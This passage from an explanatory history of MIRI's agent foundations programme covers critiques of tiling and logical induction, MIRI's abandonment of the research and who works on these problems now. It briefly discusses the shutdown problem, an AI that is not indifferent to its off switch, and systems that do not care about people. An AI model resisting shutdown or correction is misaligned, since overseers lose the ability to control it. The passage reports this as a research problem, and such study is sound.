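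A second adviser expected real agents to reason mostly by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would affect them. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates an ideal that cannot work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. His answer assumes that good heuristics approximate some ideal, which was part of the disagreement.

The same adviser proposed avoiding the obstacle by giving an agent enough extra axioms for any chosen number of successors. Soares granted that this helps in a sense, but MIRI had no plan to run such agents that was waiting only for someone to pick a large number. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and compared studying it to pulling on a loose thread. He admitted that choosing which thread to pull depends on mathematical intuition and is very hard to explain. Outsiders could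 therefore judge the choice only by its results, of which there were few in 2016.

Another adviser objected to theorems about what a reasoner achieves in the long run, arguing that a system with excellent long-run guarantees might still be confidently wrong today. A system can also miss some patterns and still be safe, if it is suitably unsure about them. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way to train a program by reward, tends to overestimate how good the program's situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this and had improved real systems. Soares thought such research was worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI.

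In an email he wrote before the reviews, Yudkowsky defended the programme by a different standard, mainly conceptual clarity. He argued that people joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, but few of them realise that making the AI indifferent to the switch is an unsolved problem. Armstrong's first method of utility indifference failed, but Yudkowsky argued that a student who knows how it failed will not repeat the mistake. He expected methods that work in real machines to have simple cores that take three paragraphs to explain, so he thought technical difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. Later work on the shutdown problem supports him to some extent, since Thornley and Hudson both took it up after MIRI's researchers had stated it and failed to solve it.

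In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a LessWrong essay about "realism about rationality" that questioned an assumption behind the whole programme, that a simple theory can describe intelligence. Physicists can define momentum with a short formula. Fitness is also a useful concept in biology, but it depends on too many details of an organism and its surroundings for a simple formula to capture. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. If so, there may be no ideal decision theory for self-improving machines to converge on, and theorems about ideal agents may reveal little about the machines people build.

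Logical induction is some evidence against this, because a single short criterion implies many properties that researchers had sought separately. But it covers only beliefs, and nobody has yet found an equally unified account of decisions.

Deep learning has since provided evidence that the reviewers of 2016 lacked. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, although nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss Gödel's theorem and themselves because they learned to discuss everything else. Aaronson added that the famous uses of self-reference in mathematics are negative. For example, it is used to prove that no program can decide which programs halt, but engineers did not need it to build a computer.

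Aaronson was writing about Douglas Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers to see self-reference as the secret of intelligence, and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that computers could never think. His point is much weaker against MIRI, because Soares and Fallenstein had not claimed that engineers needed a theory of self-reference to make AI capable. They acknowledged that applications often come before theory, and feared that powerful systems would arrive before anyone knew how to use them safely. However, the success of deep learning does count against Soares's hope in 2016 that basic research might produce a better-understood kind of AI first.

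The question came up again in December 2025, when MIRI was raising funds. A critic complained that MIRI's case had barely changed, although Yudkowsky had developed it before the rise of deep learning. A MIRI employee replied that the case had never depended on how engineers would build a powerful AI. The employee argued that it is far easier to make a very capable system that does not care about people than one that does, and that deep learning makes the problem worse because engineers train such systems without understanding them. The employee was defending MIRI's warning rather than its mathematics. The theory of tiling requires a parent agent to reason about its successor's program, so the theory is harder to apply when people understand real programs less.

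### How MIRI gave up the research

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI worked mainly on new research that required much more engineering. It kept its results private by default because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was also at its largest. In December of that year Soares announced that the effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Little of the work was public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were bad or just hard to carry out.

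The agent foundations researchers continued on a smaller scale while MIRI looked for a new plan. In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research and to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would.

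In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that such research would produce important results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funds, before deciding to part ways.

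Some readers found this puzzling. They saw a reason for MIRI to continue the research, since researchers would have time for such slow theoretical work if governments did halt AI. A MIRI staff member, who personally thought the research did more good than harm, answered that the leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it.

MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, not an error in the theory. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar point eight years earlier, when they said the work was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI soon. The employee who defended MIRI in the 2025 fundraiser still counted the team among MIRI's clear successes and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, mostly on communication and policy, and still supported a little technical research.

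### Who works on it now

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski 2024), Demski reported in August 2024 having been unemployed for a month without any funding. Some former members of the team applied for grants through a new network called AFFINE, but it received only small amounts, and for a time most of them had to raise money individually. Demski knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling.

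That changed the following spring, when Demski took on four students through a training programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, mentions grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and asks for support for 2027. It also describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. *Understanding Trust* had treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always succeeds. In the second paper, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot might damage its processor by walking into a wall.

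Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, expecting results based on probability to be strong enough and to need solutions that look less suspicious. This partly supports the advisers' doubts about proof-based agents, but Demski still regards self-trust as the central problem. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a research project Demski now offers to students that applies this problem to people and machines. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the students are to work out when the first should trust the second.

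The field remains small. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, lists four papers on tiling agents and ten on agent foundations in general. It lists another six under Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people would like to have. The theory should define what it means for two such agents to be aligned and show what kind of training would produce an AI aligned with a person. Kosoy starts from the theory of learning, so the agent must learn how its world works instead of starting with a correct description in its axioms.

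Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, works on descendants of AIXI. Wyeth asks how an ideal learner can reason about a world that contains agents as powerful as itself, which is close to the question Soares and Fallenstein raised about prediction in 2014. Slepnev, who took part in the LessWrong discussions before MIRI turned to mathematics, still publishes on the site, most recently on how programs can construct the proofs they need to cooperate.

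Researchers outside the programme have also taken up its problems. Aran Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, studies what an agent must value to remain correctable, and how much of this anyone can verify. Nayebi starts from the requirements that MIRI's researchers published in 2015, but uses the methods of mainstream computer science.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar aim but takes cryptography, not Friendly AI, as its model. It points out that early ciphers were repeatedly broken and patched until cryptographers defined security precisely and built systems to meet the definition. RESI's founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who shared a Turing Award and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute. RESI asks which safety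 properties researchers can define exactly, and which mechanisms can guarantee them under stated assumptions. It also plans to study whether the guarantees still hold when the mechanisms are combined into larger systems.

The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a cryptographer can define security as an attacker's inability to read a message, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a good outcome for humanity. RESI may avoid this difficulty by choosing narrower properties. *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, an entry on a donation site, shows that the institute accepts money from the public.

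Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has promised up to $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that wants to automate much of alignment research, both theoretical and experimental. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the rest depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The full sum would be about eleven times the funder's four general grants to MIRI combined, though Resolution has not presented its work as a continuation of agent foundations.
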